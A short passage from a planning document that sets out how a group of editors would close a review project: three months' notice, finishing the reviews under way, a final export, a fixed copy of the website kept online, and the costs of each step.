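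If the editors vote to close, they should announce a final date three months ahead and take on no new full reviews. They can use that time to finish the reviews already under way, make a last export and test that another person can open it. The website should remain as a fixed copy, with the closing date and any successor's address at the top. For the mixed plan above, three months at full cost would be about $54,000. Keeping the fixed copy on a $5-a-month server for ten years would cost another $600, so the organiser should set both sums aside from the first grant.
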